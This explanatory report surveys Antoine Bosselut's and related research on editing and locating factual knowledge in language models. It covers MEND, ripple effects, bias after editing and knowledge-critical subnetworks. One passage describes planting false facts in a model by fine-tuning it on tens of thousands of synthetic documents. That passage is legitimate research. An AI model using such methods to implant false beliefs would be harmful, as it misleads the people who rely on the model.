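# Antoine Bosselut on Editing and Locating Knowledge in Language Models

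## What editing and locating knowledge mean, and what Bosselut has said

Antoine Bosselut is a computer scientist who leads the natural language processing group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Part of his research concerns the factual knowledge inside language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model picks up facts from the large amounts of text it trains on. Some of those facts are wrong, some go out of date, and some are private or harmful. *Model editing* means changing what a trained model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining it. *Locating knowledge* means finding which part of a model its expression of given facts depends on. Bosselut has co-written papers on both since 2021. The papers bear on whether developers can change facts inside a model, whether they can find and remove the part behind a set of facts, and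 whether they would do better to keep changeable knowledge elsewhere.

### How a model expresses a fact

In the workshop slides *ChatGPT & the Future of Generative AI*, Bosselut (2023) explains how language models generate text by predicting words. The model computes a probability for each word in a fixed vocabulary, a separate algorithm selects one, and that word is added to the text before the process repeats.

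Researchers often write a fact as a *knowledge triplet*, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (cafe, IsA, restaurant). To check whether a model expresses this triplet, they turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, "A cafe is a kind of ___", and read off the probability of the missing word:

p(restaurant | "A cafe is a kind of")

A related measure is *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. For a single word, it is one divided by that probability, so a probability of 0.5 for "restaurant" gives a perplexity of 2, and a probability of 0.01 gives 100.

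The model uses only arithmetic to get from the unfinished sentence to the probability. It converts each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine them using *weights* (also called parameters), the numbers that the model learned in training. The last step produces a score for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The model contains no entry such as "cafe: restaurant" that someone could look up and overwrite, as they could in a database. It computes the answer afresh each time, from weights that also help to complete many other sentences.

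Robert West, a colleague of Bosselut's at EPFL, said in the university's *Unraveling the primordial-soup-like secrets of ChatGPT* that the knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-3 is spread across 175 billion parameters, and that "we don't know what the model knows unless we ask it". He concluded that this also makes errors hard to fix.

Testing models with triplets became common after 2019, when Petroni and colleagues introduced a benchmark called LAMA. They tested pretrained models on about 51,000 triplets without further training, and the results supported the idea that a language model can serve as a store of facts. *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023), which recounts this history, disputes that idea and argues against editing as a practice, however well any single method performs. Bosselut's slides caution more mildly that language models have "no understanding of True vs. False" and deal only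 in what is likely or unlikely, so they invent facts that sound plausible. A high probability for "restaurant" therefore shows only that the model expresses the triplet under one wording, not that it will do so under another or that anything in it marks the sentence as true.

### Where a fact sits, and whether anyone can change it

These two questions are easy to confuse, and some of the best-known work in the field has encouraged the confusion. According to a University of Toronto account, Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022 and claimed that one type of component within each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), stores knowledge as well as simple patterns. Meng and colleagues refined the claim the same year. They proposed that an MLP in the middle layers recalls the fact, and that attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, copies it to the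 output near the top. They then based an editing method, ROME, on this proposal. When such a method changes a fact, its success can seem to show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

That conclusion does not follow, as a much simplified example shows. Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, add up their scores for the word after "A cafe is a kind of". A gives "restaurant" 3 points and "bakery" 1, and B gives both 0. By any reasonable standard, the fact is stored in A. Yet an engineer can change the answer by adjusting only B to give "bakery" 4 points, so that "bakery" wins by 5 to 3. The edit works even though B had nothing to do with the original fact. The old association remains in A, and the old answer would return if someone reset B.

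Removal experiments can also mislead. Suppose that a third part of the model only recognizes the word "cafe". Removing it destroys the answer, but also everything else the model can output about cafes, so the experiment has not located this particular fact. Anyone who claims to have located a fact needs to show that other knowledge survives the removal. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, built this condition into their search for small sets of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts and leaves other abilities nearly intact.

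The condition is hard to meet because different pieces of knowledge share weights or internal representations, which is called *entanglement*. Some researchers doubt that facts have locations at all. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that language models "do not store facts in explicit locations" and that forgetting in a model resembles suppression more than deletion. This view is compatible with locating knowledge in the sense defined above, which concerns only what the expression of a fact depends on, but it counts against the stronger claim that a successful removal has erased the fact. In the example of parts A and B, an observer who saw only the answers could not tell whether the fact had been overwritten or was still stored but overridden.

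### Why anyone would edit a model

Correcting a wrong fact by retraining a model on corrected text is expensive. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) names heavy computational demands as a primary limitation of these models. Eric Mitchell, first author of the two editing methods that Bosselut helped develop, gave the same motive for editing in Stanford Engineering's *How do we fix and update large language models?*, saying that when the world changes, one would like an update that costs less than training a new model.

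Lecture slides from Stanford University (2022) give three reasons for wanting such an update: models make mistakes, their training data contain wrong labels, and correct answers become obsolete. The slides illustrate the last problem with the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", which T5, BART and GPT-3 all answered with "Theresa May". Chelsea Finn, a co-author of both editing methods, generated the example in November 2021, more than two years after May had left office. The conference presentation of *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) opened with the same question.

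Another purpose is to prevent unwanted behavior. Bosselut's slides list content that nobody wants a model to memorize: private information, copyrighted material, toxic content, stereotypes and disinformation. According to the slides, a model learns all of this "just as easily" as safe content. In one example, GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, continued a short prompt with a person's name, business address, telephone and fax numbers. A leaked telephone number has no correct answer to replace it. The developer wants the model to stop producing it, so the natural measure of success is a rise in perplexity on the unwanted text, with no comparable rise elsewhere. Bayazit and colleagues work on this kind of removal, whereas most tests of editing assume replacement, as in the prime minister case.

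### Four tests of an edit

Suppose an engineer in November 2021 edits a model that names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister so that it names Boris Johnson, who held the office at the time. Researchers commonly judge such an edit by four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the edit works on the question used to make it | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Boris Johnson |
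| Generalization | Whether it works under other wordings | Who heads the British government? | Boris Johnson |
| Specificity, or locality | Whether unrelated knowledge stays the same | Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron, as before |
| Portability | Whether facts that follow from the new one change too | In which city was the UK's prime minister born? | New York |

None of these criteria is worth much alone. A model that replied "Boris Johnson" to every question would score perfectly on reliability and generalization but fail on specificity. A model that had memorized the answer to one exact question would pass on reliability and specificity but answer "Theresa May" again when a user rephrased it. Duan, in *Relevance-based Parameter Activation for Localized Knowledge Editing*, adds scalability, which is how well a method holds up as the number of edits grows. A developer who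 needs to correct thousands of facts will care about scalability at least as much as about any single edit.

Portability is probably the most demanding of the four, and testers have to choose the questions carefully. "At which university did the UK's prime minister study?" would be useless here because May and Johnson both went to Oxford, so an unedited model could pass. The birthplace question works because May was born in Eastbourne. To answer it correctly, the model has to combine the new fact with something it already expresses about Johnson.

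*Ripple effects* are the other facts that ought to change along with an edited one. *Spillover* is a change in facts or behavior that ought to have stayed the same. Portability tests check for ripple effects and specificity tests check for spillover, but the two can use almost identical questions. After the edit, the answer to "Who leads the Conservative Party?" should also be Boris Johnson, since he succeeded Theresa May as both party leader and prime minister. The answer to "Who was prime minister in 2017?" should still be May, and the answer to "Who is the British head of state?" should not change. Telling these questions apart requires knowing how British politics works, and an editing method that receives only the new fact can get that knowledge only from what the model already contains.

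*Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* traces the difficulty to the philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how to decide what else to change after accepting a new fact. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades without finding a succinct solution, and the paper calls the conceptual foundations of model editing "shaky". This seems right, and it limits what test scores can establish, because testers can measure specificity only on the unrelated facts they thought to sample and portability only on the consequences they thought to write down.

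### Bosselut's career and his own remarks

Bosselut came to these questions from work on commonsense knowledge. He worked with Yejin Choi at the University of Washington, where he finished his doctorate in 2020, according to *Antoine Bosselut*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which funds one of his fellowships. He and Choi, with others, wrote COMET (2019), which used language models to build graphs of commonsense facts automatically. He also spent time at the Allen Institute for AI and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with Jure Leskovec and Christopher Manning. On his home page, he describes his group's subject as systems that can "model, represent, and reason about human and world knowledge". He also co-leads Apertus, a Swiss project to build large language models.

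The relevant papers begin at Stanford with MEND (2021), a method for changing facts in a model's weights, and SERAC (2022), which stores edits outside the weights. The work continued in Lausanne, as the publication list of EPFL's language processing group shows. RECKONING (2023) encodes new knowledge in a model while the model is in use. The study of knowledge-critical subnetworks appeared at a conference in 2024, as did *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, on bias and misinformation in edited models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) tracks how linguistic representations emerge during training, so it concerns language more than facts.

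Bosselut's most direct statement on locating and editing knowledge is the abstract of his talk *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning*, given at the University of Maryland on 11 October 2023 (Bosselut, 2023). He writes that language models encode implicit representations of knowledge in their parameters, but that the best methods for interpreting these representations "yield few actionable insights" on how to manipulate them to any benefit. He offered the subnetworks and RECKONING as steps toward "localizing and modifying" such knowledge. He appears to value locating knowledge mainly for what one can then do with it.

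The talk's abstract describes the subnetworks as responsible for a model's ability "to encode specific pieces of knowledge", which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper behind it. Bayazit and colleagues call the subnetworks critical for *expressing* collections of such knowledge. The paper's wording is safer because a removal experiment shows only whether the model produces a fact, not whether it still holds it. But the abstract is short and informal, so its choice of one verb is weak evidence of Bosselut's views.

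Bosselut's laboratory won a European grant in 2025 for RESPECT-LM, a project on less widely written languages. He told Petersen, in *IC Lab wins prestigious ERC Starting Grant*, that the project's algorithms would use what languages have in common while "separating out the understanding of local culture and traditions". The project description published by CORDIS, the European Union's research database, proposes algorithms that "dynamically localize, augment, and adapt" a model's representations of language and knowledge. The project reflects the same interest in finding and changing knowledge inside a model, applied here to isolating cultural knowledge.

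These remarks do not cover ripple effects or how easily edits break, so Bosselut's position on those matters has to be inferred, with some caution, from joint papers and project descriptions. Mitchell was the first author of MEND and SERAC, and Bosselut was one of five authors on each. In a dissertation covering this period, Mitchell thanks Bosselut in a long list of research collaborators, which confirms that Bosselut took part but not which ideas were his. The subnetwork and bias papers are probably a better guide, because Bosselut is the last author of both, and in machine learning the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work. Even there, the students may well have run the experiments and written most of the text, and in a paper with five authors, Bosselut would not necessarily have chosen every sentence he accepted.

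## Changing facts in the weights, and what else changes

The best early evidence that developers can change facts directly in a model's weights comes from MEND, the first editing method that Bosselut helped develop. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a way to correct a model that is too large to retrain, given one wrong answer and the right one. Developers could instead use *fine-tuning*, which means continuing the model's training on the corrected example. But fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns the exact question but not its rephrasings, and its answers to other questions may change. MEND uses small additional networks to turn the same information into a better edit.

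### How MEND makes an edit

Fine-tuning follows a *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on the example. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its gradient has one entry for each. A network that took in all of these entries would be impractically large. By the formula that Mitchell and colleagues give, even a network with no hidden layers, producing only the simplest kind of edit, would need about 137 billion weights, roughly twelve times as many as the largest model they edited.

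MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. For a single token (a word or part of a word), it is the product of two vectors, or lists of numbers:

gradient = δuᵀ

Here u is the layer's input, and δ measures how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient's entry in row i and column j is δᵢ times uⱼ. If u is (2, 1) and δ is (3, −1), the top row of the gradient is (6, 3) and the bottom row is (−2, −1). Storing the two vectors instead of the full gradient saves no space in a layer this small. In the layer of width 4,096, however, the vectors' 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries exactly.

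The MEND network takes u and δ and produces two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃. Their product is the edit:

new weights = old weights − α δ̃ũᵀ

MEND also learns the step size α. When an example has several tokens, it transforms each pair of vectors separately and adds up the results.

To train these networks, Mitchell and colleagues made many practice edits and scored each one by the probability the edited model gave to the new answer when the question was reworded, and by how far its predictions had moved on a randomly chosen input. The base model's weights stayed fixed during this training, which took less than a day on one graphics processor even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

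MEND's results were good for their time. On T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, 89% of answers to the edited questions and their rephrasings were correct, and accuracy on other questions fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fine-tuning reached 87% on T5-XXL but only 58% on the smaller T5-XL, where MEND reached 88%. KnowledgeEditor, an earlier learned editor, reached 4% at best on models of this size. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, MEND reached 88% and fine-tuning 80%, and MEND raised perplexity on other text by only a quarter as much. But the GPT-J edits taught the model ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, so these results are weak evidence about editing facts.

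MEND also became less reliable as the number of edits grew. On BART-base, a much smaller model, success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. The success rate for 25 edits is 89% in the paper's results table but 96% in its text. Even so, *HiEdit* (2026), a method for making many edits over time, builds on the same decomposition of the gradient as MEND.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT a year after MEND. MEMIT calculates its edits with a formula instead of a trained network, choosing weight changes in several middle layers that add the new facts while disturbing existing associations as little as possible. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, but the share of similar subjects for which it still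 favored the correct answer fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. In the same test, MEND had almost no effect on the model.

### What should change and what should not

Mitchell and colleagues reported two weaknesses in their own method, MEND. In one example, they edited a model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and it then named him as vice president too. They concluded that the random training inputs were too easy because they rarely resembled the edited question. They also pointed out that existing tests covered rephrasings of an edited fact but not its consequences, such as whether a model that now named Boris Johnson as prime minister would still call him a private citizen.

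The Mexican example is spillover, and the untested question about Johnson concerns a ripple effect. MEND's formula shows why it is hard to produce one without the other. Suppose that another question gives the edited layer an input v. The edit changes the layer's output for that question by

−α (ũ · v) δ̃

The number ũ · v measures how closely the two vectors align. If they are at right angles, it is zero and the edit has no effect in this layer. The size of the change therefore depends on how much the internal representations overlap. Questions about a country's president and vice president may have heavily overlapping representations even though their answers are independent, and a logical consequence of the new fact may overlap very little with the fact itself.

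*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) supports this account. It introduces a measure of overlap between the representations of different facts and uses it to predict where the effects of an edit will fall. Across several models and editing methods, the predictions correlated with the observed effects 62% more strongly, on average, than predictions based on gradients. (The paper calls unwanted changes "ripple effects" as well, a usage common in this literature.)

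*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the standard test of an edit's consequences. The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets described in the paper add up to 4,000. Each edit comes with six types of questions. The table illustrates them with an invented fact, that the musician Prince had a brother named Nicholas Carminowe.

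| Test | What the testers check | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Whether Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | Whether the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Whether the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, now include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson" | Yes |
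| Preservation | Whether Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | No |
| Relation specificity | Whether Prince's mother is still the same person | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, MEMIT and ROME, MEMIT's single-fact predecessor. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that depended on facts the model had expressed correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy across the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8% in every setting. It was much lower on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on famous ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because famous subjects have more facts attached to them.

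In at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the edited model declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer rather than returning to its old one. In those cases, the edit had therefore affected the related fact without changing it correctly.

Cohen and colleagues got the best scores by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", followed by the test question. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the average score by 29 points over ROME. For popular subjects, it raised logical generalization from 22.0% to 57.2% and relation specificity from 20.6% to 78.0%, so it was better both at producing the consequences of the new fact and at avoiding damage to other facts. These comparisons are rough, because each method was tested only on the questions left after its own failed edits were excluded. *Knowledge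 Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about this selection effect in its own use of the benchmark. It reports relation specificity of only 41% to 65% on the more recent LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, which suggests that editing still damages other facts in newer models.

MEND fails partly because its training rewarded correct answers to rephrased questions but never to questions about consequences. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, changed that reward and edited lower layers than MEND does by default. They also separated out questions whose answer appears word for word in the new fact, since a model can copy those answers. On the remaining questions about consequences, a small Llama model scored 9.2% before any edit, 8.2% with MEND, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%.

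So an edit to the weights can match the prompt on this measure, though both score low. Some of the shortfall arises because many questions concern obscure people, and the model never learned the facts needed to answer them. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset around well-known people and places. On that dataset, PropMEND scored 64.0% when the test resembled its training, but 17.7% when both the entities and the types of relation were new. The networks seem to have learned how particular relations work more than how to draw consequences in general.

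### Bias and misinformation after editing

Specificity scores count all unwanted changes equally, although some do more harm than others. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), with Bosselut as last author, looked for unwanted changes that affect particular groups of people. Their benchmark, Seesaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to facts about people's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth and native language. They tested constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT on GPT-J, and then MEMIT alone on Llama 2, Llama 2-chat, Mistral and Mistral-instruct.

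One set of tests measured whether editing a fact about one person changes what the model outputs about others. One test, for example, changed the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English and then checked whether the model still preferred English to Dutch for Barack Obama. The results were grouped by race, gender and geographic origin. When MEND changed a random person's citizenship to an African or Asian country, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from those continents. Its confidence about citizens of North American countries was less affected.

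The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Fine-tuning did the most harm to facts about people from North America and Europe, although the abstract stresses lost confidence about Asian and African subjects. With MEMIT, three of the models lost more confidence about men than about women. Even Mistral-instruct, the worst affected model, lost confidence for only 33% of the combinations of racial group and property.

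The damage was clearest when the testers edited one property of a person and asked about another. This table gives GPT-J's accuracy on the second property.

| Property edited | Property tested | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
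| Field of work | Citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Changing a physicist's recorded gender should not change their field, so the change in the first row is plainly spillover. MEND removed nearly all of the model's small ability to name the right field. Averaged over every pair of properties in the study, accuracy fell only from 0.49 to 0.42 with MEND and 0.44 with MEMIT. That drop is small mainly because the average includes tests of gender, which GPT-J passed almost perfectly before and after the edits. For the four pairs in the table, average accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.09 with MEND and 0.13 with MEMIT.

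With MEMIT on the other models, the mean change was −0.17 for Llama 2 and Mistral, −0.16 for Mistral-instruct and −0.01 for Llama 2-chat, so large average losses are not inevitable. Llama 2-chat's small drop does not show that training a model for conversation protects it, because Mistral-instruct had such training too. A drop may also be small because the model had little accuracy to lose.

Halevy and colleagues also compared longer texts that models wrote before and after edits. In one case, the edited model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". GPT-3.5 scored 59,520 pairs of texts, and three people rated a random sample of 252, all from GPT-J edited with MEMIT. The raters judged whether each of seven flaws was more present before or after the edit, and a positive average means it was more present after. For edits to gender, the average was 0.509 for sexism.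 For edits to citizenship, it was 0.172 for xenophobia, 0.081 for unprompted religious content, 0.059 for racism and 0.051 for classism. All five increases were statistically significant, while edits to field of work produced no significant increase.

The sexism result alone probably cannot show that editing *adds* bias. Most of the gender edits changed men into women, so the raters were comparing text about a man with text about a woman. If GPT-J already wrote about women in a more sexist way, the score would rise even after a flawless edit. A better control would be the unedited model's descriptions of comparable women. The same objection applies to the citizenship edits, most of which changed a person's citizenship from a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one. It does not apply to the losses in the table, because the correct answer there stayed the same.

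The findings are also limited in scope. The models date from 2021 to 2023 and have 6 or 7 billion parameters, and every test is in English. The people whose facts were edited are mostly white men, because the study drew them from an earlier dataset, and some edits, such as those to place of birth, are artificial. The human ratings cover only one model and one editing method, MEMIT. Halevy and colleagues chose it partly because fine-tuning often failed to make the edit and MEND often left the model writing incoherent text.

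### Whether newer methods do better

Newer methods have made more progress on ripple effects than on spillover. This is surprising because AlphaEdit, a well-known successor to MEMIT, was designed to reduce spillover. It permits only weight changes that have almost no overlap with the inputs through which the model expresses its existing knowledge. In the formula above, this is meant to keep ũ · v near zero for everything the developer wants to preserve.

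In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply edited facts take hold. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled that of true statements. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often establishing one aspect of a fact without the rest. The test was somewhat unfavorable to AlphaEdit because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into the single-sentence edits it accepts.

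Training on synthetic documents worked much better. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues had another language model write about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts as if the fact were true, then fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model applied the fact to questions several steps removed, and usually kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model. The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity. Putting the fact in a system prompt also led the model to use it in related tasks, in line with the RippleEdits results, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to absorb facts given in its prompt partly helped, though these facts still held up less well than those learned from documents.

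This is probably the best available answer to the RippleEdits findings, but it differs from MEND, which received only one question and one answer. The synthetic documents start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including some of its implications. Much of what follows from the fact is therefore worked out before the model's weights change. The inserted facts are also false, which complicates the interpretation of the robustness tests. A model that drops a false claim under scrutiny has arguably done the right thing, and a genuine correction would conflict less with the rest of the model's knowledge.

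Spillover remains a concern with synthetic documents. In early versions, the model brought up the inserted fact when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Their main experiments measure how firmly the new fact takes hold, not how many other facts change, so they do not address Halevy and colleagues' findings about gender and field of work.

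Work on other languages addresses one gap in the bias study and finds a further weakness. A correction made in English should also hold in Hindi. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to insert false facts into Llama 3.1 in English. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but in only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Overlap again explains part of the result. On a scale where 1 means the whole edit carries over, German inputs received up to about 0.4, and Hindi and Urdu inputs less than 0.08. The larger obstacle was that the change needed in the other language mostly pointed in a different direction from the change made in English. Extra training to align the languages helped somewhat but did some harm to the model's other abilities.

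The number of edits also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made edits one after another, as a developer maintaining a model over time would. Most methods preserved the models' general abilities for fewer than 20 edits, though larger models generally tolerated more. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or a similar method, the models returned either nothing or random characters for every input. MEMIT had handled 10,000 edits in its original test because they were made in a single batch, whereas here each edit started from weights that earlier edits had changed.

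In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a model with 31 million parameters entirely on artificial facts, six for each of up to 120,000 invented subjects. Because they knew everything the model had learned, they could check an edit against all of it instead of depending on whichever unrelated facts they happened to sample. The setup is less realistic, since the facts are only strings of numbers. Even in this simple setting, it was difficult to make the model forget one type of fact for every subject without severely damaging the rest.

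## Finding and removing the weights behind a set of facts

Bayazit and colleagues tried to suppress small sets of related facts in GPT-2, a narrower kind of forgetting. They hypothesized that a limited subset of a model's weights encodes each piece of relational knowledge the model expresses. If so, a search should be able to find those weights, which they call a *knowledge-critical subnetwork*.

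### How the search works

The method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a *mask* that determines whether to keep each weight or replace it with zero. Training works by small adjustments, which an on-off setting does not allow, so the method trains a score between 0 and 1 for each weight and removes the weight when its score exceeds 0.5.

At each step, the method tests the model that remains after the removal and adds up four penalties, or *losses*:

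L = λ₁ L_suppress + λ₂ L_facts + λ₃ L_text + λ₄ L_size

- L_suppress is smallest when the remaining model spreads its predictions for the target facts evenly over the whole vocabulary. After "A chart is a", the word "map" should be no more likely than any other.
- L_facts grows as the remaining model's predictions for other facts move away from the original model's.
- L_text does the same for ordinary Wikipedia text.
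- L_size is the average score across all the weights, so it favors removing few of them.

Each λ sets the importance of one loss. Bayazit and colleagues used 1.5 for the suppression loss and 1 for each of the losses on other facts and general text. They raised the λ for the size loss from 2 to 3 during the second half of training.

Without L_facts, the search removed only 0.2% of the weights and raised perplexity on the target facts by about 21,000. But it also raised perplexity on other facts by about 1,700, apparently because the easiest way to suppress "A chart is a map" is to disrupt every sentence of that form.

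### What the removal did to GPT-2

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, and seven sets of facts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Each set contains 11 to 19 triplets such as (chart, IsA, map), all connected to a starting word such as "communication" or "location". The table gives the average change in perplexity over the seven sets and three random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

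| What was removed | Share removed | Target facts (162.4 before) | Other facts (73.2 before) | General text (37.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by the mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Masking individual weights did what the hypothesis predicts. Masking whole neurons, which removes all the weights attached to a given input of a layer, also suppressed the target facts, but it harmed other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a single neuron helps represent many pieces of knowledge, so masking individual weights can separate those pieces more finely.

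A subnetwork of 1.4% is large for so few facts. The search covered only the dense layers (the main weight matrices) in the upper half of the model. These layers contain about 42.5 million weights, so 1.4% is roughly 595,000, or about 42,000 per triplet. These counts are calculated from the model's dimensions, not taken from the paper.

GPT-2 expressed the facts only weakly to begin with. Its perplexity of 162.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the correct word, which ranked about 45th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000. This is far better than chance, but GPT-2 would rarely have completed the sentence correctly. Removing the subnetwork lowers the probability to about 0.13% and the average rank to 366th, while random removal lowers the probability to about 0.54%. (These probabilities are approximate because the perplexities are averages.) The experiment therefore weakened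 a slight preference for the correct word, which is less impressive than stopping a model from producing a fact it reliably gives.

The increase also varied widely around these averages. It was 62.3 for the facts around "building" and 2,216.9 for those around "magnitude". For the "change" set, it ranged from 38.7 to 1,405.6 depending on the seed. The method also worked on larger versions of GPT-2, with average increases of 256, 5,780 and 537 for the medium, large and XL models, although one run on the medium model failed to suppress its target at all.

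The choice of other facts is a more serious limitation. To avoid conflicts with the targets, Bayazit and colleagues excluded every triplet that shared an entity with any target set. A mask that destroyed everything GPT-2 expresses about maps could therefore pass the test, so the WordNet results cannot rule out the problem of the part that only recognizes "cafe".

### Whether the facts are stored in the removed weights

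The search finds mostly different weights each time, which is the main evidence against the idea that the subnetwork is where the facts are stored. For three of the sets, Bayazit and colleagues compared the masks from three seeds and found that only 3 to 4% of the combined weights appeared in all three masks.

The masks still overlap far more than chance would produce. The three masks for the "communication" facts shared 34,156 weights, whereas three random masks of the same sizes would share about 25, by a rough calculation. But these shared weights do not seem to contain the facts. Removing only them raised target perplexity by just 7.9, and masks for different sets of facts overlapped about as much as masks for the same set.

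Removing all three masks together raised perplexity by 1,984.4 on the target facts and 44.9 on other facts, compared with 379.1 and 0.7 for a single mask. The paper gives the same figures for combining masks for different facts, so one of the two tables is probably a misprint. If one mask had covered everything the model used to express the facts, adding the other two should have made little difference. More likely, each mask disables only part of what supports them.

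With 42.5 million weights to choose from and fewer than 20 facts to suppress, a great many combinations of weights may work. Some might suppress "map" by upsetting a balance elsewhere in the model, much as adjusting part B changed the answer in the earlier example. The comparison with random removal does little to rule this out, because the random masks were not trained to suppress anything.

Bayazit and colleagues also removed further weights at random, in steps of 0.5%, to see whether the target facts would return, as they might if the suppression depended on a delicate balance. Small additional removals did not bring the facts back, which makes a fluke less likely. But the test does not distinguish weights that store a fact from weights that pass it along. The masks were densest in the attention layers, which on Meng and colleagues' account copy a fact to the output after an MLP has recalled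 it. If that account is right, the masks may have disrupted the copying of facts more than their storage.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give another reason to treat finding where a fact is stored and successfully changing it as separate problems. They examined *causal tracing*, the technique that Meng and colleagues used to decide where to edit. It adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject in a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The technique then restores the original representations a few layers at a time to see where this brings the answer back.

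For 652 facts in GPT-J, the tracing results explained only 0.1% more of the variation in ROME's success than the choice of layer did alone. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, leaving little variation to explain. But tracing added at most 3.2% across four editing methods and five editing goals, including erasing a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in others. They tested whole layers, not individual weights, so their results do not directly refute the subnetwork hypothesis.

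### Whether the suppression extends to other wordings

A stored fact should be available under more than one wording. Bayazit and colleagues trained each mask on a single wording per triplet, the one GPT-2 handled best, and then tested three of the masks on 20 other wordings. Perplexity on the target facts rose by between 492 and 916, while perplexity on other facts rose little or not at all. They conclude that the suppression generalizes.

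This support is weaker than it appears, because GPT-2 barely expressed the facts under the new wordings in the first place, which left little to suppress. Its average perplexity on those wordings was already 3,231, so by a rough calculation the increases amount to only 15 to 28%. On the original wordings, perplexity for the same three sets more than doubled.

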